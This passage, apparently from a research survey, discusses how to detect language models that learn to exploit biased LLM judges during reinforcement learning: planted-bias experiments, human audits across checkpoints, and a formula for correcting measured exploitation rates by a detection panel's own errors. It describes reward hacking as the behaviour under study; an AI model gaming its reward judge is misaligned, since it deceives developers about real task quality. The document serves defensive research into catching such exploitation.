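The planted-bias experiments are vulnerable to this problem because the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, was both the biased and the unbiased judge. Two of the researchers compared the unbiased scores with their own and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests the unbiased judge is generally accurate, but they sampled only 24 training steps.

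### Human audits and calibration

People are the obvious remedy for biases that models share, though they have biases of their own. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested how consistently people recognize an exploit. Five of them labelled 120 answers without knowing the score or the training step. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least three agreed on every answer. Because they worked from a definition of the exploit, the audit shows that people can recognize a known exploit but doesn't show whether they would discover a new one.

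They advise auditors to look for a suspicious feature, count it at several checkpoints, and read more closely around the steps where it starts to spread, rather than read only the latest high-scoring answers. One of their test agents compared only the first and last checkpoints and put the start of exploitation at step 631 instead of step 116.

Experts can best detect bias shared by the training judge and the panel by checking answers that the judge has just begun to accept and the panel also accepts, since no other check will flag them. If unanimous verdicts were wrong as often as in Kohli's test, 100 such answers would contain about nine errors. An auditor who checks 300 and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

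A developer can also calibrate a detector on a task with a gold-standard verifier before using it elsewhere. Suppose a panel fails to reject a share $m$ of the wrongly credited criteria and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the others. The true exploitation rate is then

$$E_{\text{true}}=\frac{E_{\text{measured}}-f}{1-m-f}$$

A measured rate of 0.18 is typical of the strong judge in medicine. With $m=0.3$, the true rate is then 0.20 if $f=0.05$ but only 0.05 if $f=0.15$. Low measured rates therefore mean little until someone has measured the panel's own errors.

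These error rates may not carry over to another field. The majority vote of Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges was correct 93.3% of the time on RewardBench but 68.0% of the time on a set of safety questions, where the judges' errors were at least as correlated. TRACE also did much better in mathematics than in programming. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which errors they share. For law or medicine, those examples would have to include expert-checked answers from that field.
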